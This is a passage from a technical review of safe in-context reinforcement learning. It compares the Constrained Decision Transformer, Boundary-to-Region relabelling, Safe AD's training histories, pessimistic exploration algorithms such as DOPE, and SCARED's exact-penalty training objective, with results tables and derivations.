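where $\text{CTG}_{\max}$ is 10 in DarkRoom, 50 in PointGoal and CarGoal, and 5 in the running tasks. A DarkRoom agent with a budget of 10 gets an RTG of 1, one with a budget of 5 gets 0.5, and one with a budget of 1 gets 0.1. The rule steers clear of the worst contradictions by asking for little reward when little cost is allowed. But it also builds in an assumption that reward has to be bought with cost, which is false wherever there is a clear path to the goal. Moreover, an episode in that version of DarkRoom returns either 0 or 1, so no logged episode ever had an RTG of 0.5. And because RTG and CTG always moved together, the tests cannot show which of them caused Safe AD's return to drift down.

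For each deployment, the November tests drew a budget from the full training range and, separately, an RTG between the lowest and the median of the teacher's best returns on the training tasks. This is a fairer test of whether an agent responds to its budget, although some pairs may be impossible to meet on some tasks. How well a network handles unusual pairs depends partly on the range of budgets in its training histories.

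### The Constrained Decision Transformer

Both inputs come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from logged data without acting. The Decision Transformer (2021) learned to predict logged actions from the states, the earlier actions and the return still to come, so that a user could later ask for a high return. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) added the cost still to come, so that users could change the cost limit after training. Methods based on a Lagrange multiplier usually fix the limit in advance and need retraining for every new one.

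The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) reads the return-to-go (RTG), cost-to-go (CTG), state and action at every step. During training, the CTG is the realised future cost. At test time, it starts at the user's limit and decreases as costs are incurred. The CTG has therefore meant different things in training and in use since the CDT was introduced. *CORMA* (2026), which introduces a newer method for offline safe reinforcement learning, describes the traditional CDT in the same way.

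Liu and colleagues did see the problem of impossible pairs, and described it with a quantity they call the reward frontier,

$$\text{RF}(\kappa) = \max_{\tau}\, R(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\tau) = \kappa,$$

the highest return among logged episodes that cost exactly $\kappa$. A pair is infeasible if its reward target lies above the frontier at its cost target. Their remedy is to make up training examples for infeasible pairs. The program picks a cost target and an excessive reward target, finds the logged episode with the highest return whose cost is within the cost target, and shifts that episode's labels so that they start at the chosen pair.

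Suppose the pair is a return of 120 at a cost of 10, and the highest-return episode with a cost of at most 10 returned 80, with the costs 0, 1, 0 and 2 from the table above. The relabelled episode keeps the same actions but starts with an RTG of 120 and a CTG of 10. This trains the network to keep to the cost target and forgo the extra reward when the two targets conflict. Relabelling also changes the CTG labels from 3, 3, 2, 2 to 10, 10, 9, 9, which are the remaining-budget labels. So CDT trains on a mixture of labels, with realised future cost in the original episodes and remaining budget in the relabelled ones.

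The relabelling was essential in tests on five simulated robot tasks. In the results below, rewards of 0 and 100 correspond to the lowest and highest returns in the data, and cost is a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| CDT without relabelled episodes | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
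| Decision Transformer with a CTG input added | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

The plain Decision Transformer with a CTG input exceeded the limit on all five tasks, and in one of them its cost was nearly 12 times the limit. Giving a network its budget as an input is not enough to keep it within the limit. CDT stayed within the limit on all five tasks, but its reward was about three points lower. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues held the cost target fixed and kept raising the reward target. The cost stayed below the limit with the relabelled episodes but climbed past it without them. They acknowledge that badly chosen targets can still harm CDT's performance and that avoiding violations altogether remains difficult.

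### Treating the cost input as a limit

CDT kept within the cost limit less reliably on a wider set of tasks. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other methods on the 38 tasks of DSRL, a benchmark of logged data for safe reinforcement learning. CDT's average cost exceeded the limit on 17 of them. It stayed within the limit on all five of its original tasks, so the earlier result holds up, but those tasks were favourable to CDT.

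Su and colleagues blame the equal treatment of the return target and the cost limit. Missing a return target slightly does little damage, but a cost limit determines whether behaviour is acceptable. A network that learns to match costs also has very little relevant data. When a user asks for a cost of 10, the useful examples are the logged episodes that cost about 10, and there may be few of those. Lower-cost episodes with good returns are labelled with their own costs, so they teach the network little about what to do with a budget of 10. Su and colleagues also tried asking for a cost below the real limit as a safety margin, but the trade-off between reward and safety was unstable.

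Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), changes the data and leaves the training loss as it was. It discards every logged episode whose total cost exceeds the limit $\kappa$, then shifts the CTG labels of the rest,

$$\hat{C}'_t = \hat{C}_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau)\big).$$

Since $\hat{C}_t$ is the episode's total cost minus the costs incurred so far, the total cancels out and $\hat{C}'_t$ is $\kappa$ minus the costs incurred so far, which is again the remaining budget. CDT applies this kind of shift only to its made-up examples, whereas B2R applies it to every episode it keeps. B2R discards episodes whose total cost exceeds $\kappa$, so every remaining example stayed within the budget on its label.

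| Group of tasks | CDT reward | CDT cost | B2R reward | B2R cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Su and colleagues report that B2R stayed within the cost limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. In the three tasks where it failed, a robot drives or walks in circles near a boundary, and high returns in the data came with high costs. B2R earned less reward than CDT in two of the three task groups, so part of its safety comes from caution. In the driving tasks, it was safer than CDT and earned far more reward. The reported costs are averages over three different limits, so they can hide violations in single episodes.

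The best evidence for the labels themselves comes from an ablation on nine of the tasks, which removed one component at a time. Without the shift, costs rose in nearly all of them, often past the limit, while rewards stayed the same. Without the discarding step, costs also rose and results varied more between training runs. A theorem bounds B2R's chance of exceeding the limit, but it assumes most of what one would want to prove, namely that the network implicitly predicts costs accurately and plans to stay below the limit by a margin.

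B2R's discarding and shift both use a single value of $\kappa$, so unlike CDT, it needs a new dataset and more training for each new limit. The November version of Safe AD gets ceiling labels without this restriction, because its teacher received a randomly drawn budget for each history and the log recorded the remaining budget at every step.

CDT and B2R also address an easier problem than safe ICRL does. They learn from logs of the task they are tested on, and their context is a short window of recent steps. They do not have to find a hidden hazard in one episode and remember it in the next.

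### CDT on the in-context tasks

Kwon and colleagues included a version of CDT in their November 2026 tests. It trained on the same histories as Safe AD, with the same transformer and the same four positions per step. Final return is the average return over the last three episodes of a deployment. In PointGoal and CarGoal, it equals the success rate.

| Environment | Agent | Final return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
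|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | CDT | 0.010 | 2.14 | 0.108 | 0.43 |
| DarkRoom | Safe AD | 0.894 | 3.85 | 0.229 | 0.60 |
| PointGoal | CDT | 0.326 | 16.98 | 0.195 | 8.5 |
| PointGoal | Safe AD | 0.173 | 10.04 | 0.139 | 4.2 |
| CarGoal | CDT | 0.468 | 20.97 | 0.270 | 9.5 |
| CarGoal | Safe AD | 0.489 | 14.77 | 0.207 | 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah | CDT | 284.9 | 22.06 | 0.239 | 20.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 206.7 | 3.70 | 0.123 | 2.5 |
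| Ant | CDT | 387.0 | 43.24 | 0.364 | 40.5 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 0.356 | 2.2 |

In DarkRoom, CDT violates its budget less than half as often as Safe AD, but it almost never finds the goal, so the low rate is weak evidence that it is safe. In the running tasks, it is faster than Safe AD but incurs much higher costs, with a mean above 15, the largest budget tested. The choice of training data does not seem to explain the high cost, at least in HalfCheetah, where CDT's mean cost never fell below 18.5 when Kwon and colleagues retrained it on five other mixtures of strong and weak teachers.

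However, the November version changed CDT from Liu and colleagues' design. The original reads an updated RTG and CTG at every step, while the November version has them only as prefix tokens, extra items at the front of the context that apply to the whole context. The network would have to calculate the remaining budget by adding up the costs in its history and subtracting the sum from the number at the front. It was also trained with Safe AD's settings instead of settings tuned for it. The results are therefore weak evidence against CDT itself. They may be more informative about where to put the budget in the input, since both networks had the same histories and record of costs, but only Safe AD had a running count of its remaining budget. That difference would explain the high costs in the running tasks quite well, but it doesn't obviously explain why CDT fails to find the goal in DarkRoom.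 A direct test would have to move the two inputs while keeping everything else the same.

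## Choosing the histories the agent learns from

A network trained by Algorithm Distillation copies how the agent that produced its training log explored. If that agent ran into hazards at random until an optimiser changed its weights, the network learns to predict random collisions. If the agent slowed down as its budget ran out, the network can learn to do the same. Kwon and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that Safe AD can learn only the behaviour its histories show. Researchers have tried three kinds of history for safe ICRL: PPO-Lagrangian's training record, an expert's actions with random errors mixed in, and the record of a scripted teacher that adjusts its search to its budget.

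### Training records from PPO-Lagrangian

For the original Safe AD in DarkRoom, Moeini and colleagues recorded 50,000 steps of PPO-Lagrangian training at each of three cost limits. In the other four environments, they kept the limit at zero and recorded 2 to 5 million steps, compared with the usual 1 to 2 million in offline benchmarks. PPO-Lagrangian raises its multiplier only after costs exceed the limit, so every history starts with a high-cost phase. Moeini and colleagues deliberately kept that phase because Safe AD takes a cost target as an input and needs examples at many costs. A run with a limit of zero provides them as its costs fall from high to almost zero.

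These records show improvement that is too slow for deployment. A DarkRoom episode lasts at most 30 steps, so 50,000 steps contain at least 1,667 episodes, while the deployed agent gets 50. PPO-Lagrangian never had to find a goal within a few attempts, because each weight update changed its action probabilities only slightly. Thinning the histories to fit the context makes the improvement look faster, but it may also remove the collisions that caused it. The network then trains on histories in which the agent hits an obstacle in one episode and avoids a different one in the next, with nothing in the record to explain the change.

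Safe AD learned DarkRoom from this data, though more slowly than SCARED. In PointGoal and CarGoal, its return rose over the episodes but its cost did not fall, and in a later evaluation of the same models it reached the CarGoal goal only about 5% of the time. In HalfCheetah and Ant, its return was below zero in every episode. As the Ant agent's context grew, its cost rose and its return fell. The HalfCheetah agent never incurred any cost, which suggests that it barely ran. It could well have learned this from histories with a cost limit of zero, but nobody has tested that explanation, and it doesn't account for the Ant results.

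More data of the same kind helps up to a point. When Moeini and colleagues cut the DarkRoom data to 5% of its size, the network behaved randomly on the test tasks. However, for their May 2026 paper, Kwon and colleagues retrained Safe AD on PPO-Lagrangian histories, with a new search for good training settings. They reported that their baselines still either failed to cut cost consistently or lost too much return.

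### An expert with random errors

Collecting a full learning history for every task takes a lot of computation. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) use less computation to produce records that improve over time. Their method, AD-EPS, imitates learning by taking a fixed, competent policy and replacing its action with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. In each history, $\varepsilon$ starts at 1, so every action is random, then falls a little after each action and stays at zero for the last 10% of the data.

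Without costs, this works surprisingly well. Networks trained on such records found unseen goals in Dark Room and in a related task with a hidden key and door. They could also outperform their data. In one Dark Room experiment, Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering $\varepsilon$ early, so the best policy in the records scored 6.36, about 40% of the optimum, but the trained network scored 14.08. A network can therefore continue a trend of improvement beyond the end of its data, so the rule that a distilled agent learns only what its histories contain is too strict for reward.

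The method failed when Moeini and colleagues tried it in DarkRoom with obstacles. They blame the noise, which varies the agent's actions at random and does not amount to a structured search. The formula for the noisy expert shows why this matters for hazards. With $n$ possible actions and $a^*(s)$ the expert's choice in state $s$,

$$\pi_\varepsilon(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*(s)] + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

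Suppose there are five actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and an obstacle lies to the agent's right. The expert knows the map and never steps right on purpose, so the chance of a collision is $0.5/5 = 0.1$. After a collision the chance is still 0.1, because the formula doesn't depend on past costs. As $\varepsilon$ falls, collisions become rarer at the same rate for obstacles the agent has already hit and for those it hasn't. If the agent learned from its collisions, the rate would drop sharply only for obstacles it had already hit.

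The expert's deliberate moves are no better as training data, because they avoid obstacles that have not yet appeared in the history. On a new map, the network cannot know where those obstacles are. The goal is easier to infer from such data because there is only one, and a single reward in the context shows where the expert has been heading.

The evidence against AD-EPS comes from a single comparison in one environment. Zisman and colleagues tested on held-out goals from the same grid, whereas Moeini and colleagues added obstacles and also moved goals and obstacles towards the edge. The PPO-Lagrangian version performed better under the same shift, so the noisy histories are worse for this task, but the result doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the costs.

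### A teacher that searches within its budget

In November 2026 Kwon and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm with a scripted teacher. It works in two phases:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{T}}(\cdot \mid H, B) = \begin{cases} \text{Search}(H, B) & \text{until the first reward or cost in } H,\\ \text{Expert}(H, B) & \text{afterwards,}\end{cases}$$

where $H$ is the history with the current state and $B$ the remaining budget. In DarkRoom, PointGoal and CarGoal, the event that ends the search is the first reward, which gives away the goal. In HalfCheetah and Ant it is the first cost, which means that the robot has just exceeded the hidden speed limit.

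This teacher acts only on observations, rewards, costs and episode boundaries, all of which the network will also have. Unlike the noisy expert, it doesn't know where the goal and the hazards are. Kwon and colleagues checked this by rerunning the teacher on the logged observations alone, and it reproduced every DarkRoom history. For the other environments, they ran the check on separate histories. Every change in the teacher's behaviour that isn't due to its own randomness therefore has a cause that the network could find in its context.

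In DarkRoom, the searching teacher tries a move it has not yet made from its current cell with probability

$$p = 0.1 + 0.9\,\min\!\left(\frac{B}{15},\, 1\right),$$

and otherwise waits. After two waits in a row it must try a move. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost, and when its cell has no untried moves left it walks to the nearest cell that has one. At a remaining budget of 15, $p$ is 1.0 and the teacher never waits. At 3 it is 0.28. Counting the waits, one untried move then takes $1 + 0.72 + 0.72^2 \approx 2.2$ steps on average.

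A shrinking budget slows the teacher's search but never stops it. When the budget is used up, $p$ is still 0.1, and the rule about two waits means that the teacher tries a new move about every 2.7 steps. It can therefore still try around eleven new moves in a 30-step episode, any of which might hit an obstacle. Once the teacher has found the goal, it follows the shortest known path without an observed cost, and the budget no longer affects what it does.

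The navigation teacher plans routes on a grid of 0.1-metre cells. It minimises a route's length plus a penalty for each cell within 0.25 metres of a place where the robot has incurred a cost. The penalty is 0.3 per cell while at least half of the episode's budget remains and 1,000 after that, so a short cut through a known hazard can be the better route early in an episode, but later almost any detour is better. To search, the robot visits the points of a coarser grid in turn, skipping those near known hazards once less than half its budget remains. When the budget runs out, it moves off any known hazard and stands still. Unvisited ground carries no penalty at any budget.

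In the running tasks, the teacher raises its speed in steps. Suppose the hidden limit for a HalfCheetah is 3.2 m/s. The robot might start at 1.0 m/s and go up by 0.5 every 25 steps, so it crosses the limit at 3.5, after 125 steps, and drops back to 3.0. In later episodes, if the remaining budget allows, it runs for 25 steps at the midpoint between its fastest cost-free speed and its slowest costly one. The first midpoint is 3.25, which incurs a cost, and the next is 3.125, which doesn't, and each test halves the gap between the two speeds. The teacher also uses up budget deliberately by running at the slowest speed known to incur cost for as long as the remaining budget allows.

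The teacher tests a higher speed only if it has at least 1 plus its estimate of the cost of slowing down again left in its budget. That estimate also starts at 1, so a history with a budget below 2 should never get past its starting speed. Budgets in these tasks range from 0 to 15, so this affects about one history in eight. Staying slow is sensible when the budget is tiny, but the network learns from these histories to run slowly for a whole deployment, whatever the true limit is.

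The script sets only the destination or the speed. Neural network controllers, which Kwon and colleagues trained with PPO for between 6 and 30 million steps, produce the movements needed to reach that point or hold that speed.

### How often the teacher overspends

The teacher receives its budget at every step but still exceeds it quite often. Kwon and colleagues collected half of their histories with a strong expert and half with a weak one. Once the search is over, the weak expert earns about half as much reward as the strong one. The weak expert is an earlier version of the same controller or, in DarkRoom, the strong expert with 30% random actions.

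| Environment | Teacher with weak expert | Teacher with strong expert | Safe AD on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 5.3% | 5.0% | 22.9% |
| PointGoal | 25.8% | 11.5% | 13.9% |
| CarGoal | 33.4% | 12.7% | 20.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 25.6% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Ant | 12.5% | 7.3% | 35.6% |

The figures are shares of episodes over budget. The teacher's figures, in the last column, come from training tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Still, Safe AD goes over budget about as often as its teacher in three environments and much more often in DarkRoom and Ant. The harder test layouts may explain the gap in DarkRoom, but Ant has no such shift, so the network has probably copied its teacher imperfectly there. For example, it may run slightly too fast, which would fit its small overruns, about 6 on average.

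Kwon and colleagues do not describe removing over-budget episodes from the training data. Su and colleagues' Boundary-to-Region method discards such episodes, but the same filter would be harder to apply here because an in-context learner needs whole histories. The teacher also often discovers where the hazard is during an over-budget episode.

### Fixed and dynamic budgets

Kwon and colleagues collected the histories in two ways. With a fixed budget, every history starts with the highest budget in the environment's range, which is 15 in DarkRoom and the running tasks and 50 in the other two. With dynamic budgets, each history gets a budget sampled uniformly from the range.

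At a fixed budget of 15, a remaining budget of 3 appears in DarkRoom only after twelve collisions in one episode. The network can then learn what the teacher does at the end of a disastrous episode, but not how it opens an episode with 3 to spend. To measure such gaps, Kwon and colleagues divided the range of the return-to-go (RTG) and cost-to-go (CTG) inputs into a 20 × 20 grid and calculated how evenly the logged steps spread over its cells:

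$$\text{Entropy} = \frac{1}{\log 400}\sum_{i=1}^{400} p_i \log\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of all logged steps that land in cell $i$, and empty cells add nothing to the sum. The value is 1 if the steps are spread evenly over all cells and 0 if they all land in one. In DarkRoom, it rises from 0.549 with fixed budgets to 0.935 with dynamic ones, which is equivalent to going from an even spread over about 27 cells to one over about 271.

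It is also nearly automatic, since drawing budgets at random necessarily spreads out the budget input. Kwon and colleagues computed a second measure that reflects the teacher's behaviour, using the return and cost it actually accumulated over longer stretches. By that measure, the dynamic histories cover slightly less than the fixed ones in DarkRoom and the running tasks, and about the same in navigation.

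The table compares Safe AD trained on the two kinds of history. The fixed-budget results follow from the differences that Kwon and colleagues report.

| Environment | Entropy, fixed | Entropy, dynamic | Final return, fixed | Final return, dynamic | Mean cost, fixed | Mean cost, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.549 | 0.935 | 0.727 | 0.894 | 4.66 | 3.85 |
| PointGoal | 0.346 | 0.551 | about 0.09 | 0.173 | 9.20 | 10.04 |
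| CarGoal | 0.371 | 0.560 | 0.242 | 0.489 | 13.23 | 14.77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.707 | 0.894 | 170.0 | 206.7 | 4.51 | 3.70 |
| Ant | 0.696 | 0.906 | 312.5 | 350.9 | 4.55 | 5.55 |

Dynamic budgets improve return in every environment, but they lower cost only in DarkRoom and HalfCheetah. The clearest success is DarkRoom, where return improved and cost fell in all three training runs, and the violation rate fell by 8.5 percentage points. In the navigation tasks, the agent reaches the goal about twice as often but incurs somewhat more cost, which may be an acceptable trade-off. The Ant result is mostly noise, since the violation rate changed by +8, −14 and +30 percentage points in the three runs.

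Test budgets cover the whole range, so the fixed-budget networks are also tested on starting budgets that were absent from their training. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The comparison supports the modest advice to train on the budgets one expects to use. Testing whether varied budgets teach anything more general about caution would require budgets outside both training sets.

### Strong and weak experts

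The network should learn better from the strong expert, which is also the safer of the two in every environment. To see how each expert's histories affect the network, Kwon and colleagues trained it on mixtures with different shares of strong-expert histories, using half as many histories per task as in their main experiments. The results for Safe AD are as follows.

| Environment | Return, 0% strong | Return, 75% | Return, 100% | Violation rate, 0% strong | Violation rate, 75% | Violation rate, 100% |
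|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.709 | 0.777 | 1.087 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.239 |
| PointGoal | 0.205 | 0.172 | 0.142 | 0.170 | 0.133 | 0.140 |
| CarGoal | 0.280 | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.257 | 0.207 | 0.240 |
| HalfCheetah | 166.4 | 303.5 | 462.5 | 0.173 | 0.105 | 0.298 |
| Ant | 188.7 | 295.8 | 419.2 | 0.272 | 0.154 | 0.480 |

Return generally follows the quality of the expert (PointGoal is the exception), but safety does not. Raising the share of strong histories from 75% to 100% removes the less safe teacher from the data, yet the violation rate rises in all five environments and roughly triples in the running tasks. The network trained only on strong histories exceeds its budget in 48% of Ant episodes, compared with 7.3% for the strong teacher.

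A known weakness of imitation might explain this. A network's small errors lead it into situations its expert never faced, where the training data has no examples of what to do. Weak histories contain more mistakes and so more recoveries from them. However, the pattern rests on three training runs per mixture, and the results don't change smoothly across the intermediate mixtures, so it supports keeping some weak histories but doesn't establish how many.

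Laskin and colleagues found that a network trained on expert episodes alone mostly fails to explore. The strong histories here avoid that problem because they still contain the search, but they don't show gradual learning. The teacher performs poorly until one informative event and well almost immediately afterwards, so the network learns a particular search followed by a particular way of using the result. This is narrower than the general learning procedure that Algorithm Distillation was designed to copy, but it may be more useful over a few dozen episodes.

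### What the new teacher can take credit for

The new Safe AD has positive returns in HalfCheetah and Ant, and it reaches the goal in about half of its late CarGoal episodes, while the old version stayed near 5%. It also has a higher return than the old version in every DarkRoom episode. Results in PointGoal hardly changed. Kwon and colleagues state that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the histories. The old version trained on only 8 tasks per environment, while the new one trained on 309 in DarkRoom, 128 in each navigation environment and 64 in each running environment. The training settings and the meaning of the CTG input also changed, and the old results came from earlier evaluations with different test tasks and targets.

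They also did not include a teacher that searches in the same way but ignores its budget. The comparison of fixed and dynamic budgets doesn't test this, since the teacher reads its remaining budget in both. So the systematic search may account for most of the gain and the budget-dependent part for little. They did not run the teacher itself on the test tasks either, which would have shown how many of the network's violations came from the teacher and how many the network added.

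Another limitation is that Kwon and colleagues, as they note, wrote the search rules, the experts and the switching events separately for each kind of environment. The rules contain a lot of knowledge about what is hidden. For example, the running teacher homes in on a single speed limit because its designers knew there was exactly one, and that going faster would reveal it. Someone who wanted a safe in-context learner for a new kind of machine would first have to know how to explore it safely, which is much of the original problem.

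### Cautious exploration with a guarantee

The theory of CMDPs offers exploration rules that are not tied to one environment. The best-known line of work starts from a policy known to be safe and moves away from it only as fast as the data allow. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) requires the expected cost to stay within the budget in every episode, including during learning. The agent doesn't know how its actions change the state or what they cost, but it gets a baseline policy and that policy's expected cost $\delta_b$, which must be below the budget $\delta$.

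For the first $K_0$ episodes, DOPE simply runs the baseline and counts what happens. After that it plans a new policy before each episode, using a cost estimate that is too high on purpose and a reward estimate that is too high as well:

$$\bar c = \hat c + \beta + H\beta^p, \qquad \bar r = \hat r + \frac{3H}{\delta - \delta_b}\,\beta + \frac{H^2}{\delta-\delta_b}\,\beta^p .$$

Here $\hat c$ and $\hat r$ are the average cost and reward observed for an action in a state, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The terms $\beta$ and $\beta^p$ measure uncertainty about the immediate outcome and about the next state. Both shrink roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action, so four times as many tries roughly halve the uncertainty. The planner looks for the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost fits the budget. It also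 assumes that the environment behaves as favourably as the data allow, which is the second kind of optimism in the name Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration.

An action that the agent has never tried thus has both a high estimated reward and a high estimated cost. The reward term encourages the agent to try the action, and the cost term limits how often it may do so. Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm uses satisfies the constraint. An earlier algorithm with the same guarantee, OptPess-LP, was so pessimistic that in their tests it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches.

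The baseline is essential because, when an agent knows nothing about a task, there is no guarantee that its first episode will be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that results with zero violations generally assume a limit on the harm of any single step and a baseline that stays under the budget by a known margin. Such a baseline is easy to find in DarkRoom, where the agent can stand still, but standing still reveals nothing about any other cell.

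These algorithms are very slow by the standards of in-context learning. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduced the excess pessimism in DOPE and shortened the guaranteed length of the baseline phase to the order of

$$K_0 \sim \frac{H^3 S^2 A}{(\delta-\delta_b)^2},$$

with $S$ states and $A$ actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. For the larger DarkRoom grid, with 169 cells, five actions, 30 steps, a budget of 5 and a baseline that stands still, that comes to about 150 million episodes. The deployed agent has 50. The bound covers much worse tasks than DarkRoom, where moves are predictable and one visit settles what a cell costs, so a tailored version could be far quicker. But the published experiments are small and long. Yu and colleagues ran 200,000 episodes on a problem with three states.

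The guarantee also concerns expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, from October 2026, describes an algorithm that mixes an exploratory policy with the baseline so that the constraints hold in every episode. With a budget of 5, for example, an agent could explore with probability 1/6, at a cost of up to 30, and otherwise stand still. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, also from October 2026, instead sets a limit for each step, so a low-cost step cannot make up for a high-cost one. It allows some violations during exploration but bounds their total.

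Even so, histories from a cost-pessimistic algorithm would show caution before the first collision, which the November teacher's histories lack. The navigation teacher assumes that unvisited ground carries no cost and avoids a hazard only after hitting it. A pessimistic agent assumes that unvisited ground carries a high cost until it has evidence to the contrary. In DarkRoom, this means following the counting rule that keeps a strict limit, under which the agent enters unknown cells only while at least 1 of the budget is left. A teacher that followed this rule would never exceed its budget, though it would make discoveries more slowly when the budget is small. The actual teacher keeps trying moves after its budget is gone.

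Two papers give some reason to think that a network could learn such behaviour. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) reports that a transformer trained on 100,000 records of LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to options whose rewards are uncertain, performed about as well as LinUCB itself. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a decision-pretrained transformer matched classical exploration algorithms on bandit problems. Neither experiment involved costs, and a network could match an algorithm's average score without matching its caution in the rare situations where caution matters. Chen and colleagues' finding that such networks can score like a Bayesian method without using Bayesian reasoning suggests that this could happen.

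Nobody appears to have distilled DOPE or any other cost-pessimistic algorithm into an in-context learner. The algorithm's guarantee would not apply to a distilled copy, because the proof requires exact counts and an exact solution to the planning problem, and a network that imitates the resulting actions only approximates both.

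## Pretraining the agent by reinforcement learning with a cost penalty

SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual) pretrains the agent by reinforcement learning instead of on a teacher's histories, and its training objective includes a penalty for exceeding the cost budget. Moeini and colleagues present it as the first method for safe ICRL.

### One multiplier for all episodes

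SCARED starts from the every-episode limit. With a budget of $\delta$, the expected overspending in episode $k$ is

$$g_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta,$$

which is negative when the expected cost is below the budget. There are $K$ constraints, one per episode, and the usual Lagrangian gives each its own multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K G(\tau_k)\Big] - \sum_{k=1}^K \lambda_k\, g_k(\pi).$$

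Moeini and colleagues object that using a separate multiplier for each episode forces the designer to fix $K$ before pretraining. If some training runs have fewer episodes, the later multipliers get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. A run with more than $K$ episodes has no multipliers for the extra episodes. The constraints also share one cost function and one budget, so there is little reason to weight them differently.

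A single shared multiplier avoids these problems, but adding up the $g_k$ would again limit only the average cost across episodes. Suppose the budget is 8 and two episodes have expected costs of 4 and 12. Their $g_k$ are −4 and 4, which sum to zero, so the penalty is zero at any value of $\lambda$ even though the second episode is 50% over budget. The plain sum also penalizes cost that the budget allows. For example, cutting the first episode's cost from 4 to 3 would raise the score by $\lambda$.

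SCARED therefore counts only the positive part of each episode's overspending:

$$L_\Sigma(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^K [g_k(\pi)]_+ .$$

In the example, the first episode contributes nothing and the second contributes 4, so the penalty is $4\lambda$. Training alternates between improving the policy under this objective and adjusting the multiplier according to the worst episode:

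$$\pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_\pi L_\Sigma(\pi, \lambda_t), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \big[\lambda_t + \eta \max_k g_k(\pi_{t+1})\big]_+ .$$

If the step size $\eta$ is 0.1 and the worst episode's expected cost is 4 over budget, the multiplier rises by 0.4. It falls only if every episode has an expected cost below 8, so low-cost episodes cannot make up for a high-cost one.

### What an exact penalty does

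The two-route example from the first section shows why the positive part also makes training steadier. The risky route has return 10 and cost 8, the careful route has return 6 and cost 2, and the budget is 5. If the agent takes the risky route with probability $p$, its expected return is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $2 + 6p$. The best policy within the budget has $p = 1/2$ and an expected return of 8.

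An ordinary Lagrangian scores the policy as $6 + 4p - \lambda(6p - 3)$, which is a straight line in $p$. The maximum is at one end or the other unless $\lambda$ is exactly 2/3, which is why the policy in the earlier example kept jumping between the two routes. SCARED's score is

$$6 + 4p - \lambda\,[6p - 3]_+ .$$

The score rises with slope 4 up to $p = 1/2$. Beyond that point, its slope is $4 - 6\lambda$, which is negative for any $\lambda$ above 2/3. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the multiplier again rises to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.9 the best policy is the even mixture, whose expected cost is exactly 5, and the multiplier stops changing.

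A penalty with this property is called exact in optimisation. Once its weight is large enough, maximising the penalised objective solves the constrained problem, and increasing the weight further doesn't change the solution. By contrast, an ordinary Lagrangian with too large a multiplier would make the agent take the careful route every time and leave part of its budget unused.

### The fixed-point theorem

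Moeini and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A fixed point is a pair $(\bar\pi, \bar\lambda)$ of a policy and a multiplier that the two updates leave unchanged, meaning that $\bar\pi$ maximises $L_\Sigma(\cdot, \bar\lambda)$ and the multiplier update returns $\bar\lambda$ for every sufficiently small step size. At every fixed point, the policy satisfies all $K$ constraints and has the highest return of any policy that does. Conversely, every such optimal policy is part of a fixed point.

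The theorem assumes that expected return and expected cost are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, and that the constrained problem has an optimal policy. It also assumes a zero duality gap, meaning that the Lagrangian with separate multipliers, set to their best values $\lambda_1^*, \dots, \lambda_K^*$, has the same maximum as the constrained problem.

At a fixed point, the policy $\bar\pi$ is optimal. Because the multiplier $\bar\lambda$ doesn't move, the worst episode's cost is exactly at its limit if $\bar\lambda$ is positive, and at or below its limit if $\bar\lambda$ is zero. Every episode is therefore within its limit. The penalty is then zero for both $\bar\pi$ and any optimal policy $\pi^*$, so $L_\Sigma$ equals the plain return for both. Since $\bar\pi$ maximises $L_\Sigma$, its return is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, and it can't be higher because $\pi^*$ is optimal.

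The other direction uses duality. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected total return and $p^*$ for the best return within the constraints, every policy satisfies

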